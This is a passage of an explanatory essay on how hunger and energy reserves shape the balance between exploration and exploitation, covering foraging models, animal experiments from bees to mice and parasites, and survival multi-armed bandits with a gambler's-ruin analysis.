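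The energy-budget rule predicts that a hungry bird near dusk should choose the more variable food source, and Dall and Johnstone's sampling model predicts that it should sample less. These predictions seem to conflict, but they can both be right, because a variable meal can save the bird tonight and information can't help until later. An experimenter who sees a hungry animal choose the less certain of two options can't tell from that choice alone whether it is seeking variation or information.

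### Working backwards from dusk

To weigh hunger, time and danger together, Houston and McNamara use *state-dependent dynamic programming*. It finds the best action for every combination of reserves and time by starting at the end, where the outcome is known, and working backwards. This is called backward induction. For a bird that must survive until dusk at time T with reserves of at least R, the calculation is

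V(x, T) = 1 if x ≥ R, and 0 otherwise

V(x, t) = max over actions a of (1 − d_a) Σ P_a(y) V(x − 1 + y, t + 1), with V(0, t) = 0.

Here V(x, t) is the best achievable chance of survival with x units at time t, d_a is the chance that a predator kills the bird during action a, and P_a(y) is the chance that the action yields y units of food. The sum runs over all possible yields. The 1 is the energy the bird uses at each step.

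This example uses the version of the new patch in which every visit is a fresh draw, with no predators and an agent that needs 3 units at dusk. With one step left, the agent's best chance of survival is 0.2 with 1 or 2 units and 1 with 3 or more. These values determine the best choice one step earlier. If an agent with 2 units stays at the known patch, it keeps its 2 units and has a single trial at the end, so its chance of survival is 0.2. If it goes to the new patch now, it reaches safety with probability 0.2 and otherwise has 1 unit and another 0.2 chance, for a total of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. It should therefore go now. The same calculation applies to every level of reserves and every earlier step.

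Reserves don't protect an exploring agent from predators. Suppose a hawk kills 10 per cent of visitors to the new patch. On the last step before dusk, the agent with 2 units now has an 18 per cent chance of surviving a visit, down from 20, but it still has no chance if it stays away. The agent with 4 units has enough reserves to survive an empty patch, yet its chance of surviving a visit falls from 100 per cent to 90. Similarly, a full battery makes exploration safer for a robot that might run out of charge, but not for one that might roll into a ditch.

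McNamara and Houston review a range of such models and conclude that no model of risk-sensitive behavior is universal. In each case below, the options have the same mean, and the table gives the best one at each level of reserves.

| Situation | Very low reserves | Fairly low reserves | High reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves grow on average, and feeding never stops | Steady | Steady | Steady |
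| Reserves shrink on average, and feeding never stops | Variable, in some cases | Variable, in some cases | Steady |
| Reserves grow on average, and night is approaching | Steady | Variable | Steady |
| Reserves grow on average, with certain patterns of interruption | Steady | Variable | Steady |
| Reserves grow on average, surplus food goes into offspring, and the animal may die of other causes | Steady | Steady | Variable |

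In the interruption case, whether a bird should seek or avoid variation can change twice as its reserves rise. A bird with very low reserves could starve within a few steps, so it avoids variation. With slightly higher reserves, its main danger is a spell of bad weather that would outlast them, so it accepts variation for a chance to build them up. With high reserves, it only has to avoid losing them, so it avoids variation again.

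Caution has a large advantage in the simplest case, where reserves grow on average and feeding never stops. Suppose the bird gains one unit with probability p at each step, loses one with probability q, and otherwise stays level. If p is greater than q, its chance of ever starving from x units is (q/p)^x. A bird with 5 units starves 3 per cent of the time when p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, but 33 per cent of the time when p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, although its average gain is the same. An urgent need for food doesn't justify the riskier option here, because the steadier one will probably provide enough.

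An animal benefits more from adjusting its choices to its reserves when those reserves shrink on average. In one of McNamara and Houston's examples, a bird loses an average of 0.02 units of reserves per step and can store up to 20. Its long-run death rate is 27.9 per 10,000 steps if it always uses the least variable option and 37.5 if it always uses the most variable one. If it switches between them according to its reserves, the rate falls to 14.8.

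A mistake in one direction can reduce survival much more than a mistake in the other. In the models with nights and a positive average gain, a bird that never gambles dies only slightly more often than one that follows the best policy, whereas one that always gambles dies much more often. The situations that call for gambling are rare, since a bird in one of them will probably die that night anyway. *Fatness and fitness* describes a similar asymmetry in its models of animals that stop foraging at a fixed level of reserves. Setting that level too low reduces survival much faster than setting it too high, because starvation rises steeply below the best level while predation rises slowly above it. An agent with a positive average gain and only a rough idea of its requirements should therefore err toward too large a reserve.

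None of these calculations includes learning. Adding it requires another variable in the table for the agent's current beliefs, because two agents with equal reserves may know different things about the new patch.

### Reserves as information about the environment

Reserves and prospects are separate variables, but in nature they tend to be correlated. An animal that has been finding plenty of food is usually fat, and since good and bad periods last for a while, it can expect to keep finding food. In *Trust your gut*, Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018) investigated how well an animal could manage if its reserves were its only evidence about the food supply.

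The simulated forager uses 1 unit of its reserves per step, stores up to 100 units, and finds food items worth 5 or 6 units. At full effort, it finds an item on 70 per cent of steps in good periods and 30 per cent in bad ones, and periods last 100 steps on average. More effort finds more food but also exposes the animal to predators. Dynamic programming gives the best effort at each level of reserves for animals with different kinds of knowledge. One always knows whether the period is good or bad. Another estimates this from its successes and failures using Bayes's rule, the mathematically correct way to update a probability. A third can sense only its reserves.

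Over 2,000 steps, roughly a winter, the survival of the Bayesian and the reserve-sensing animals differed by 0.04 per cent. The difference stayed below 1 per cent under most other conditions. It was larger when periods lasted only about 20 steps and differed greatly in food, because reserves then changed too slowly to keep up with the food supply. When the animals were adapted to the wrong rate of change, those that sensed only their reserves sometimes survived better than those that always knew the current conditions, because knowing the current conditions doesn't help much if the animal is wrong about how long they will last.

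The best foraging effort also depended on the combination of reserves and conditions. Below 30 units, an animal that knew the conditions should forage harder when food was scarce, to avoid starving. Above 30, it should forage harder when food was plentiful and wait for better times when it was scarce. *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain during dieting* reports the same reversal in a related model, and finds that animals should store more where shortages tend to last longer. These models concern how hard to forage rather than how much to explore, but they imply that hunger may affect exploration in two ways, by making failure more dangerous and by indicating that the usual places are no longer good enough.

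A machine's reserves may not indicate how much its environment provides. A fruit-picking robot, for example, recharges from the mains whenever it returns to the shed, however much fruit it has found. Its charge depends on how far it has travelled since then, so low charge is a reason to return but not evidence that the orchard is running out of fruit. The robot would need a separate record of recent harvests to judge how much fruit it is likely to find.

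### Gathering information by default

The models so far derive the value of information from its effect on survival. On the *information primacy* hypothesis, by contrast, animals in an uncertain environment gather information continually, without waiting for a particular use for it. Its supporters developed it partly to explain *contrafreeloading*, in which an animal works for food although the same food is freely available beside it. This takes more effort than eating only the free food, but an animal that has sampled the alternatives will know where to go if the free food runs out. Bean, Mason and Bateson (1999) explain in *Contrafreeloading in Starlings* that, on this hypothesis, information gathering should decrease when a more intense motivation such as hunger displaces it.

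Inglis and colleagues (2001) simulated the hypothesis in *An information primacy model of exploratory and foraging behaviour*. The simulated animal grows steadily hungrier and can reduce its hunger by visiting places that may contain food. It may be uncertain whether it has visited a place before, how much food the place holds, and whether its information is still current. A visit reduces all three uncertainties, and the model gives most weight to recent information. The animal follows verbal rules expressed in mathematical form and doesn't calculate the best action. The simulation reproduces contrafreeloading, patrolling and several other behaviors, so the hypothesis is sufficient to generate them. The simulation doesn't show that an animal following these rules would survive better than one following others.

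Bean and colleagues list other possible explanations, including that probing or pressing levers is rewarding in itself and that animals are wary of unfamiliar food sources or attracted to them. They also point out that it is unclear what the hypothesis predicts about uncertainty. An animal might sample less in a very changeable environment, because what it learns soon becomes useless, or in a constant one, because it has nothing left to learn. Their starlings did acquire useful knowledge, but those that sampled less had no measurable gap in what they knew.

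Newer work supports parts of the idea. Anselme (2023), in *Exploratory search*, argues that exploration requires different psychological mechanisms from exploitation because an exploring animal is trying to resolve uncertainty. Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*, tested whether seeking information for its own sake is a reasonable strategy. Their simulated foragers had to work out which of two patches was currently better. At each step, a forager could observe again or commit to a patch, and both actions used time from a fixed budget. Committing sometimes gave misleading feedback, and the better patch could change after each commitment. The researchers used backward induction to find one strategy that maximized reward and another that maximized information. The reward-seeking strategy earned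 slightly more on average, but the information-seeking one earned its rewards more consistently.

Under the energy-budget rule, a more consistent income helps an agent whose average income is comfortably above its requirement and harms one whose average is below it. Seeking information by default makes income more consistent, so it would suit an agent that is doing well. This fits the claim that hunger should suppress information-seeking. But an observation in this task takes only time, and the strategy might lose its advantage in consistency if observing could be fatal.

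A rule for reducing exploration also can't depend on hunger alone. A hungry agent has reason to explore less only while it has known food to eat. Once its patch is exhausted, it has to search however hungry it is, and a rule that reduced exploration whenever reserves were low would keep it there until it starved.

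## What foraging and host-switching animals do

Hunger makes some animals explore more and others less. In the experiments below, hungry animals mostly explored less when familiar food was within reach and more when it wasn't. The two-patch example predicts this, because an animal with a dependable food supply has something to lose by trying elsewhere. The evidence is weak, though, because few of the animals were in any danger and the pattern comes from comparing different species in different tests.

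### When familiar food is within reach

Katz and Naug (2015), in *Energetic state regulates the exploration–exploitation trade-off in honeybees*, taped honeybees into plastic straws and trained each one to associate a certain odour with sugar. They then gave half the bees a small drink of sugar solution and the rest nothing. Three hours later, each bee smelled two odours in quick alternation, one from either side of her head. The researchers counted her head turns as exploration and the time she held out her proboscis, her drinking mouthpart, as exploitation. They recorded the odour she faced one second after the test ended as her choice.

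One experiment offered about 73 bees a familiar odour and a new one. Fed bees turned their heads more, held out the proboscis for less time and chose the new odour more often than starved bees did. This supports the argument that need should reduce exploration.

Another experiment, with about 120 bees, used two familiar odours. One had come with strong sugar (45 per cent on average) in eight training trials, including the last four. The other had come with weak sugar (15 per cent) in only four trials. Katz and Naug interpret information primacy as predicting that fed bees should choose the weak-sugar odour, because they know less about it. Fed bees turned their heads more than hungry bees, but hunger had no detectable effect on choice, and both groups preferred the strong-sugar odour.

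Katz and Naug suggest that information is worth seeking only when uncertainty is above some threshold. The result is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because after four trials a bee had little left to learn about the weak odour, and choosing it meant passing up sugar three times as strong.

*Learning and Decision Making Along a Nutritional Gradient* (Katz, 2019) reports a test of whether the starved bees turned their heads less because they were weak. In about 82 untrained bees, hunger made no significant difference to head turns or proboscis extension. To separate the effects of the colony's hunger from those of the individual's, Katz also kept bees in hives with either plenty of honey or very little, then fed some individuals and starved others. Bees that perform the waggle dance, which directs nestmates to food, adjusted their balance of exploration and exploitation to the colony's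 stores more than the bees that follow the dances did. A bee's own energy is therefore only part of the internal state that affects her behavior.

The bees risked nothing by turning their heads, so these experiments can't show whether hunger makes bees more careful about fatal mistakes. The results fit Dall and Johnstone's idea of information as a luxury better than they fit the argument from danger.

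Freely walking fruit flies gave a similar result. In *Internal states drive nutrient homeostasis by modulating exploration-exploitation trade-off*, Corrales-Carvajal, Faisal and Ribeiro (2016) fed female flies for three days on a diet that was rich in amino acids, poorer in them, or without any. Each fly then spent two hours alone in an arena with nine patches of yeast, which supplies amino acids, and nine of sugar. Counting both mated and virgin flies, the experiment had five groups of 15 to 35.

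When mated flies from the rich diet moved between yeast patches, they went to a distant patch about 75 per cent of the time, to a neighbouring one about 25 per cent of the time, and almost never back to the one they had just left. Flies short of amino acids made fewer long trips and returned to the same patch much more often. Those with no amino acids in their diet also settled down to feed sooner, making their first yeast visit of at least 30 seconds after a median of 4.4 minutes, compared with 12.4 minutes on the poorer diet.

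None of the diets made the flies eat more sugar. The flies responded to a shortage of one nutrient, which a single measure of hunger would not have captured. As a deprived fly fed on yeast during the test, she travelled farther between patches and returned less often to the same one. This change within individual flies makes it less likely that the groups contained different kinds of fly, although it could also reflect the longer time spent in the arena.

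Corrales-Carvajal and colleagues point out that a deprived fly avoids the risk of testing patches of unknown quality. But they also found that deprived flies moved faster, turned more sharply and covered more ground while on a patch, which they accept could be called local exploration. Hunger may have reduced the distance over which the flies explored without reducing how much they explored. The same would be true of a fruit robot that stopped visiting new rows at low charge but searched the trees near the shed more thoroughly.

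Chi, Fu and colleagues, in *Hyperdopaminergic States Bias Explorations–Exploitation Trade‐Off in Foraging and Impair Survival*, studied mutant flies with excess activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. With food freely available, the mutants ate and survived normally. When food was scarce and they had to forage, they explored too much, ate too few meals and died. Amphetamine, which also raises dopamine activity, reduced survival if flies received it while foraging, but not if they received it while learning where the food was. The flies therefore probably had trouble using what they had learned. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to showing that exploring at a bad time can be fatal.

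Other tests found smaller effects or none. In *Finding a path*, *Drosophila* larvae searched a small area equally intensively whether they had gone without food for zero, three or six hours (17, 18 and 17 animals). The paper suggests that larvae, which do most of a fly's feeding, may need to search this way however recently they have eaten. Hungry *C. elegans* roundworms seem to stop searching sooner and accept food they might have rejected earlier. *Accept-reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study* models worms that at first pass by most of the thin patches of bacteria they meet. The model fits better when a worm becomes more likely to stay and feed the longer it has been away from food.

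### When the animal has to find food

A hungry animal that knows of no food nearby has nothing to exploit. In *Energy state affects exploratory behavior of tree sparrows in a group context*, Lee, Kuo and Chu (2016) released wild-caught sparrows into an unfamiliar aviary with grain hidden under small piles of sand. Each of the 42 sessions used four new birds, two that had eaten that morning and two that had fasted for 13 hours. All of them flew straight into the plants for cover. In 36 of the 42 sessions, the first bird to come down to the open ground was a fasted one.

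The fasted birds also started about three-quarters of all trips to the ground. In all 21 sessions with the grain in ten small piles, they started more trips than the fed birds before any bird had found food. They made these early trips without evidence of food and when the ground might have hidden a predator, which supports the argument that need should increase exploration.

The fed sparrows could wait for a hungrier bird to land first. If a hawk had been watching, it would probably have attacked the first bird to land, and the others could have learned of the danger at no risk to themselves. Waiting meant eating less, but how much less depended on how the food was laid out. With ten small piles, fasted birds ate 15 grains on average and fed birds 9. With two large piles, which the first finder couldn't empty before the others arrived, the averages were 14 and 11, and the difference wasn't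 statistically significant. A fed sparrow on its own might have explored sooner, since it would have had no hungrier bird to wait for.

The fast was also mild, hardly longer than a winter night. The birds were hungry but not close to starving, so the experiment doesn't cover the lowest row of the models, where one failed trial is fatal. Lee and colleagues reconcile their result with the honeybee one by noting that in the aviary, gathering information didn't conflict with getting food, since a sparrow had to do one to do the other.

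Hungry mice explore more even when the object isn't food. Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025), in *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, let nine hungry and eight sated mice get used to an empty arena for two days and then put an unfamiliar object in it. The hungry mice spent longer at the object but didn't approach it more often. They were also less guarded and spent more of their time with the tail exposed, whereas a wary mouse keeps its tail safely behind it as it stretches towards something new.

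The mice had learned to collect liquid food some distance from a shelter. In a further test, a mechanical "monster" charged with a loud noise whenever a mouse crossed a certain line, though it never touched the mice. Sated mice almost stopped collecting food, while hungry mice carried on. This shows that hunger makes mice accept more apparent danger, but it isn't evidence about exploration, because the mice already knew where the food was.

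Kamath and colleagues also used software to divide the mice's movements into short recurring units and measured how predictably one followed another. Hungry mice explored more than sated ones, but their movements were more predictable, whether or not the object was present. Raising ε in a hungry agent would therefore imitate a hungry mouse poorly, because ε-greedy choice can increase exploration only by adding randomness.

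Biologists call the rival arguments the *asset protection principle* and the *state-dependent safety hypothesis*. According to the first, an animal in good condition should avoid risk because it has more future offspring to lose. According to the second, it can take more risk because it is more likely to survive. *Poor nutritional condition promotes high-risk behaviours* (Moran, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, 2021) pooled many studies to compare the two and found evidence that, on average, animals in greater need take more risks. But an average over all kinds of risk-taking can hide the difference between the bees and the sparrows. An animal can also take a risk without exploring, for example by feeding in view of a predator.

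### How well the energy-budget rule has held up

The rule grew out of a 1980 experiment in which Caraco, Martindale and Whittam offered yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, a choice between a feeder that always held the same number of seeds and one that varied around the same average. Birds getting more energy than they needed preferred the constant feeder, and birds getting less than they needed preferred the variable one. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, the researchers also worked out how much the birds valued each number of seeds. Each extra seed added less value than the one before for well-supplied birds, but more for birds running short.

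The dark-eyed junco, a related species, also behaved as predicted over part of the range of energy budgets. Bacon (2010), in *Both the past and the present affect risk-sensitive decisions*, reports that these birds preferred the constant reward when they had energy to spare and were indifferent when their intake just matched their needs. The energy-budget formula implies this indifference, because a bird that expects to end the day right at the threshold is equally likely to survive at either feeder.

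Later work gave the rule less support. Bateson (1997) called it the most often tested prediction of risk-sensitive foraging theory, but wrote that evidence for the theory was still scarce. After three decades of experiments, Kacelnik and El Mouden (2013) concluded in *Triumphs and trials of the risk paradigm* that most studies had failed to find the predicted switch and that the share of failures had grown over time. They think journals probably favoured positive results, so the true record may be worse. They also argue that researchers should never have expected the early successes, mainly because the theory assumed that the animals knew all the probabilities.

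An animal has to learn those probabilities from its own meals. Suppose a feeder is empty half the time, and a bird gives up on it after three empty visits in a row. One bird in eight will give up after its first three visits, no matter how much food the feeder provides on average. An observer would conclude that the bird avoids variable food, although it has only stopped exploring too soon.

Kacelnik and El Mouden recommend replacing the assumption of perfect knowledge with realistic models of learning and perception, including Weber's law, under which animals judge the difference between two quantities relative to their size. A feeder that holds 1 or 5 seeds equally often has the same average as one that always holds 3. But 1 is a third of 3, while 5 is less than twice 3, so an animal that compares ratios gives the bad outcome more weight, and the constant feeder looks better. The effect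 reverses with waiting times because the smaller number is now the good outcome. A wait of 1 or 5 seconds therefore looks better than a constant wait of 3.

According to *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules*, animals usually avoid variation in the amount of food and almost always prefer variation in the delay before it arrives. Energy reserves shift these preferences in some studies, but the basic pattern can be explained without reference to survival.

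Some recent experiments still support the rule. Banerjee and Thaker (2025), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, trained Indian rock lizards to associate one dish colour with two mealworms and another with either none or four, at equal odds. They then gave 24 lizards two choices every day, and another 22 two choices every third day with no food in between. The lizards that ate daily chose the variable dish about 42 per cent of the time, and the starved lizards chose it about 57 per cent of the time.

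The difference is statistically clear and in the predicted direction, but it is far from a complete switch in preference. The rule also depends on whether the average return would leave the animal short, which Banerjee and Thaker didn't measure. The starved group ate about as many mealworms as the other group over roughly three times as many days, yet the two groups' average changes in weight didn't differ significantly. A lizard uses little energy, so the starved group may have been getting enough food. If so, its preference for the variable dish would be a response to hunger that the rule doesn't explain.

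*Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* reports that rats spent less time at patches with variable rewards than at patches with steady ones when the next patch was a short trip away. When the trip was long, which makes the whole environment poorer, they spent as long at variable patches as at steady ones, so they no longer avoided variable rewards but didn't prefer them either.

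Lim and colleagues argue that their version of the rule, which applies only near the survival threshold, fits the findings better. Testing it would require knowing how far each animal is from that threshold. Depriving one group of food for longer than another, as in the lizard experiment, shows only which group is closer.

The rule's poor record in animals doesn't affect the arithmetic. A machine that knows its requirement, its expected income and the spread of that income can calculate z and act on it. But the failures weaken the claim that evolution has tested the rule and built it into animals generally, so a designer can't cite animal behavior as proof that the rule works in practice.

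### Leaving a host

For a parasite, the host is both home and food supply. If it leaves, it gives up a host it knows for one it may never find, and it can seldom go back. The fruit robot would be in the same position if it left its only charger for another that might or might not exist. Let h be the probability of dying on the way. The parasite does better to leave when

(1 − h) × (value of an average new host) > value of the present host.

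A host can offer mates as well as food. Bandilla, Hakalahti-Sirén and Valtonen (2008), in *Patterns of host switching in the fish ectoparasite Argulus coregoni*, infected rainbow trout with fish lice, crustaceans that cling to a fish's skin, and recorded which lice changed fish. Switching increased only once the lice were adult. Mature males switched more when their fish carried no potential mates, while females mostly stayed where they were whether or not males were present. Switching was dangerous because fish ate a substantial number of the free-swimming lice.

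A male without a mate gains little from staying on his current host, however well it feeds him, because females rarely move and one is unlikely to come to him. If, for illustration, 40 per cent of travelling lice die and half the other fish carry a female, leaving gives him a 30 per cent chance of reaching one, compared with almost none if he stays. This is the argument that need should increase exploration, applied to mating. A female without a mate has the same need but stays, because a male will probably come looking for her. A young louse that left to find a mate would risk its life before it could breed.

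Hunger and mating can also affect behavior in the same way. The mite *Macrocheles subbadius* can live freely or as a parasite on fruit flies. In experiments, mated females were more likely than unmated ones to attach to a fly, and both became more likely to attach the longer they had starved. This too looks like need increasing the willingness to try something different, but flies are food for the mites, so the mites may have been going to the best food available. They were also selective. They preferred injured flies to healthy ones, and flies already carrying a moderate number of mites were more likely than uninfected flies to pick up more. Starving mites seem to look for easy hosts, which is a fairly cautious way to switch to parasitism.

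The host's condition also matters to organisms that help their hosts. *Dispersal of a defensive symbiont depends on contact between hosts* (2015) reports six experiments on a symbiont that protects the animal it lives on. Its movement to new hosts depended on whether hosts touched, and on their health and size. Contact affects h, because a symbiont that can move directly from one host to another doesn't have to survive a journey. Health affects the value of the present host, which will be worth nothing if it dies. For an agent, these correspond to waiting until exploring is safe and to noticing that the usual source is failing, neither of which depends on the agent's own reserves.

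Plant-eating insects also change hosts, and the change can be harmful. Desurmont and Weston (2014), in *Switched after Birth*, raised viburnum leaf beetle larvae on a shrub that suits them and moved some to poorer species in their last stage before pupation. Of the larvae that stayed on the good shrub, 90 per cent pupated, compared with between 50 and 77 per cent on the three poorer shrubs, though there were only about ten larvae per shrub. Larvae that still needed to feed soon died without leaves, so a poor host was much better than none.

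The researchers chose these moves, so the figures show the harm from switching but not when a larva would choose to switch. In a separate test that let larvae choose, Desurmont and Weston put 20 at a time between two shrubs and recorded their positions a day later, with three repeats for each pair of shrubs and each weight class. Overall, 73 per cent of the larvae preferred the good shrub to a poor one. Heavier larvae, which were closer to pupating, had weaker preferences than lighter ones.

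The heavy larvae were less choosy, which probably means that they explored less. If so, they don't support the argument that need reduces exploration, even if we treat them as animals that can tolerate a mistake because nearly all their needs are met. Desurmont and Weston assume that a larva wanders until it meets a plant it will accept, so one that accepts almost anything stops looking sooner. A larva about to pupate has few meals left in which to benefit from a better plant, and the models predict less sampling near the end of a foraging period for the same reason. Some heavy larvae may also have lost interest in food. In the first experiment, 46 of the 100 larvae pupated within a day without eating.

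Time and reserves interact more clearly in parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in or on other insects. In many species the female also has to feed herself, often on nectar, in places without hosts. She can't lay eggs while she looks for food, but if she never feeds, she dies early. The backward calculation for the bird at dusk can also determine how she should divide her time, if it is changed to maximize the number of eggs she lays instead of her chance of survival.

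Suppose she uses one unit of reserves per hour and lays one egg per hour spent among hosts. If she searches for food for an hour, she has a 50 per cent chance of finding a meal that will last her for the rest of her life. With one unit left, her expected number of further eggs is as follows.

| Hours of life left if she finds food | Eggs if she stays with hosts | Eggs if she looks for food |
|---|---|---|
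| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The five hours include the hour she spends searching. A hungry wasp should go and feed if she has plenty of time left, but near the end of her life she should ignore her hunger and keep laying eggs, even though this will kill her.

The wasp should sometimes look for food before she is down to her last unit of reserves. With two units and five hours left, she lays 2.75 eggs on average if she searches at once, compared with 2.5 if she first spends an hour among hosts, because searching early leaves time for a second attempt. With four units, staying with the hosts is better, at 4 eggs to 3.5. When she should leave therefore depends on both her reserves and her remaining time, as it does for the foraging bird. But she already knows the returns from both activities, and in this model the only thing she learns that could change a later decision is whether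 she has found a meal. Someone who saw only that hungry wasps leave their hosts might mistake this for exploration.

### Separating curiosity from hunger

Hunger changes how much an animal wants food, and this alone can look like a change in exploration. Suppose a bee chooses between two odours by softmax with temperature τ = 1, and gives the new odour a value of 1. If she is hungry and values the familiar sugar at 3, she picks the new odour 12 per cent of the time. If a meal lowers the value of the sugar to 1, she picks it 50 per cent of the time, although neither τ nor the value of the new odour has changed. Katz and Naug's fed bees could have chosen the new odour more often for this reason. Their check on untrained bees doesn't exclude it, because those bees had no familiar sugar whose value a meal could lower.

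The extra head turns are harder to explain this way, although a bee extending her proboscis towards one odour may have less opportunity to turn towards the other. The two measures were negatively correlated (−0.44 in one experiment and −0.23 in the other), which would be expected if bees trade off exploration against exploitation, but also if the two movements interfered with each other.

Hunger can also make animals more active. An animal that moves more will meet more new things even if it has no interest in them, which could explain part of what the sparrows did. Hunger may also change an animal's senses. Grima, Haberkern and colleagues (2025), in *Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience*, review evidence that hunger strengthens responses to food cues in part of the mouse brain and alters how worms and flies respond to chemicals. A hungry animal might go to a distant patch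 because it can now smell it. Grima and colleagues add that the danger of predators affects whether animals forage even after allowing for nutritional state, so two equally hungry animals in different surroundings may behave differently.

The mouse experiments deal with these problems best, because Kamath and colleagues could change hunger signals without changing how much the animals had eaten. In 13 sated mice, they artificially activated certain neurons that normally become active during fasting. These mice ate more than the 12 controls did, spent longer at the new object and exposed their tails more, but didn't move any faster. Silencing the same neurons in 8 hungry mice reduced exploration compared with 6 controls, without changing speed. It didn't change how much they ate either, so the drop in exploration wasn't just a loss of appetite.

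The researchers traced the effect to dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a brain region where dopamine seems to signal threats. Hungry mice released less dopamine there when they backed away from the object. When the researchers triggered dopamine release in this region in nine hungry mice near the object, they spent less time near it than nine controls did, though they ate as much afterwards. Hunger therefore seems to make mice explore partly by making the object less alarming.

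Copying that mechanism would be risky. Hunger may give an agent good reason to accept a greater danger, but not to believe that the danger is smaller. If low reserves reduced the agent's estimate of the chance that an action is fatal, it would take risks that even a desperate agent should refuse. The fruit robot with 11 units of charge would lower its estimate of the chance of running out just when a wrong move could drain its battery.

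An animal can also become less afraid without wanting to learn more. The hungry mice stayed longer at the object, and their dopamine response to it faded faster, but the experiment didn't test whether they knew more about it afterwards. Movement isn't a better measure of wanting to learn. All the yeast patches in the fly arena held the same food, so a sated fly that moved between them had little to learn and may have left only because she had no reason to stay. Male fish lice travel to find females, so anything they learn about the fish on the way is incidental.

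A stronger test would measure whether animals use the information they gather. An experimenter could let hungry and sated animals choose freely between a familiar food source and several unfamiliar ones, then remove the familiar source and bring both groups to the same level of hunger. If the sated animals had been gathering information, they should find the best alternative sooner than the other group. Bean and colleagues did not find a knowledge gap between starlings that sampled more and those that sampled less. This is a difficulty for information primacy, because it suggests that some apparent information-gathering adds little to what an animal knows.

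## Exploring with a limited budget: survival bandits

In the animal experiments, nobody could measure how much closer to death a failed trial brought the animal. A *multi-armed bandit* is simple enough that we can calculate this exactly. In this problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines, or arms, each with an unknown average payout. In every round the gambler plays one arm and sees only what that arm pays. The arms never change and are always available, so the gambler only has to learn which one is best.

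Researchers score a bandit algorithm by its *regret*, the reward it misses by not always playing the best arm:

regret after T rounds = μ\*T − expected total reward

Here μ\* is the best arm's average payout. An ε-greedy agent with a constant ε wastes a fixed share of its rounds, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Better algorithms explore less as they learn. Their regret grows only like log T, which makes it *sublinear*: the average loss per round falls towards zero. One of them, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), plays the arm with the highest value of

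average payout so far + √(2 log n / n_k),

where n counts all plays and n_k counts plays of arm k. After 100 plays, an arm with only 4 of them gets a bonus of 1.52, and an arm with 50 gets 0.43, so UCB keeps returning to neglected arms. Thompson sampling instead draws a plausible average for each arm from its current beliefs and plays the arm with the highest draw. Both make most of their mistakes early, when a mistake costs a few units out of a long game.

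The survival bandit, which entered the literature with *Open Problem* (2019), makes early mistakes expensive. The agent starts with a budget B, and each reward X, positive or negative, changes it:

B_t = B_{t−1} + X_t

In a survival bandit, play ends permanently when the budget reaches zero. The budget is the only part of the agent's condition that matters, which makes this the simplest formal model in which the right amount of exploration depends on remaining reserves. Unlike in the older budgeted bandit, where every play reduces the budget until it runs out, a good arm here refills the budget, so the agent may play forever.

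*The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) gives the examples of an investor who can go bankrupt and a drug trial that stops if the patients' total outcome falls too low. The same mathematics applies to both, although stopping the trial is a safeguard rather than a catastrophe.

### The gambler's ruin

Suppose an arm wins 1 unit with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 1. It gains 0.2 units per play on average, but it can still ruin the player. Let r be the probability that the budget ever falls one unit below its present level. Either the next play loses, or it wins and the budget then has to fall by two units, which has probability r². Therefore

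r = 0.4 + 0.6r².

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and 2/3 is the right one for an arm that gains on average. A player with 5 units goes broke only if the budget falls by a net one unit five times, which has probability (2/3)⁵, or about 13 per cent.

The earlier formula for a bird whose reserves grow on average gives the same answer, since 2/3 is the chance of losing divided by the chance of winning. *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined* (Perotto, Vakili and colleagues, 2021) applies it to bandits. If the arm wins half the time or less, a player who never stops is certain to be ruined.

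When ruin happens, it tends to happen early. Players who go broke from 5 units do so after 25 plays on average, while a player who reaches 25 units has only a 0.004 per cent chance of ever going broke. An ordinary bandit algorithm does most of its exploring at the start, when the risk of ruin is highest.

Suppose the player knows this arm and loses one unit trying another. The loss raises the chance of ruin from 13.2 to 19.8 per cent for a player with 5 units, but only from 0.030 to 0.045 per cent for a player with 20. It therefore lowers the poorer player's chance of survival by over 400 times as much as the richer player's. If both have a long game ahead, what they might learn is worth about the same to each, so the richer player should explore more.

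The safest arm may also not be the one that pays most. Riou and colleagues mainly study arms that can win 1, lose 1 or leave the budget unchanged. A play that changes nothing only delays the outcome, so the chance of ruin from B units is (P(lose)/P(win))^B. They used these three arms in a simulation:

| Arm | Lose | No change | Win | Average gain | Ruin from 9 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 13.4% |
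| Slow | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Losing | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 100% |

An agent that knew these odds could play the slow arm until it had 30 units and then switch to the fast one. Its total chance of ruin would be about 0.3 per cent. Building up the reserve would take about 420 rounds and reduce its income by 21 units, compared with the 2,000 units the fast arm yields on average over 20,000 rounds. When arms can only win or lose 1 unit, the safest arm always has the highest average reward too, which is why Riou and colleagues added the possibility of no change.

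### Why no policy is best on every problem

Nearly all the reward in a long game goes to agents that survive it. An agent that goes broke ends with a total of about −B, however it played, and B is small beside T. Riou and colleagues therefore use the approximation

expected total reward ≈ P(no ruin) × expected total reward without a budget limit.

An algorithm can lose reward by choosing poor arms while it survives, as in an ordinary bandit, or by going broke too often. *Survival regret* counts both losses. With the fast arm, each extra percentage point of ruin probability reduces expected reward by about 20 units over 20,000 rounds and 2,000 units over 2 million. This loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, while a good algorithm's ordinary regret grows only like log T.

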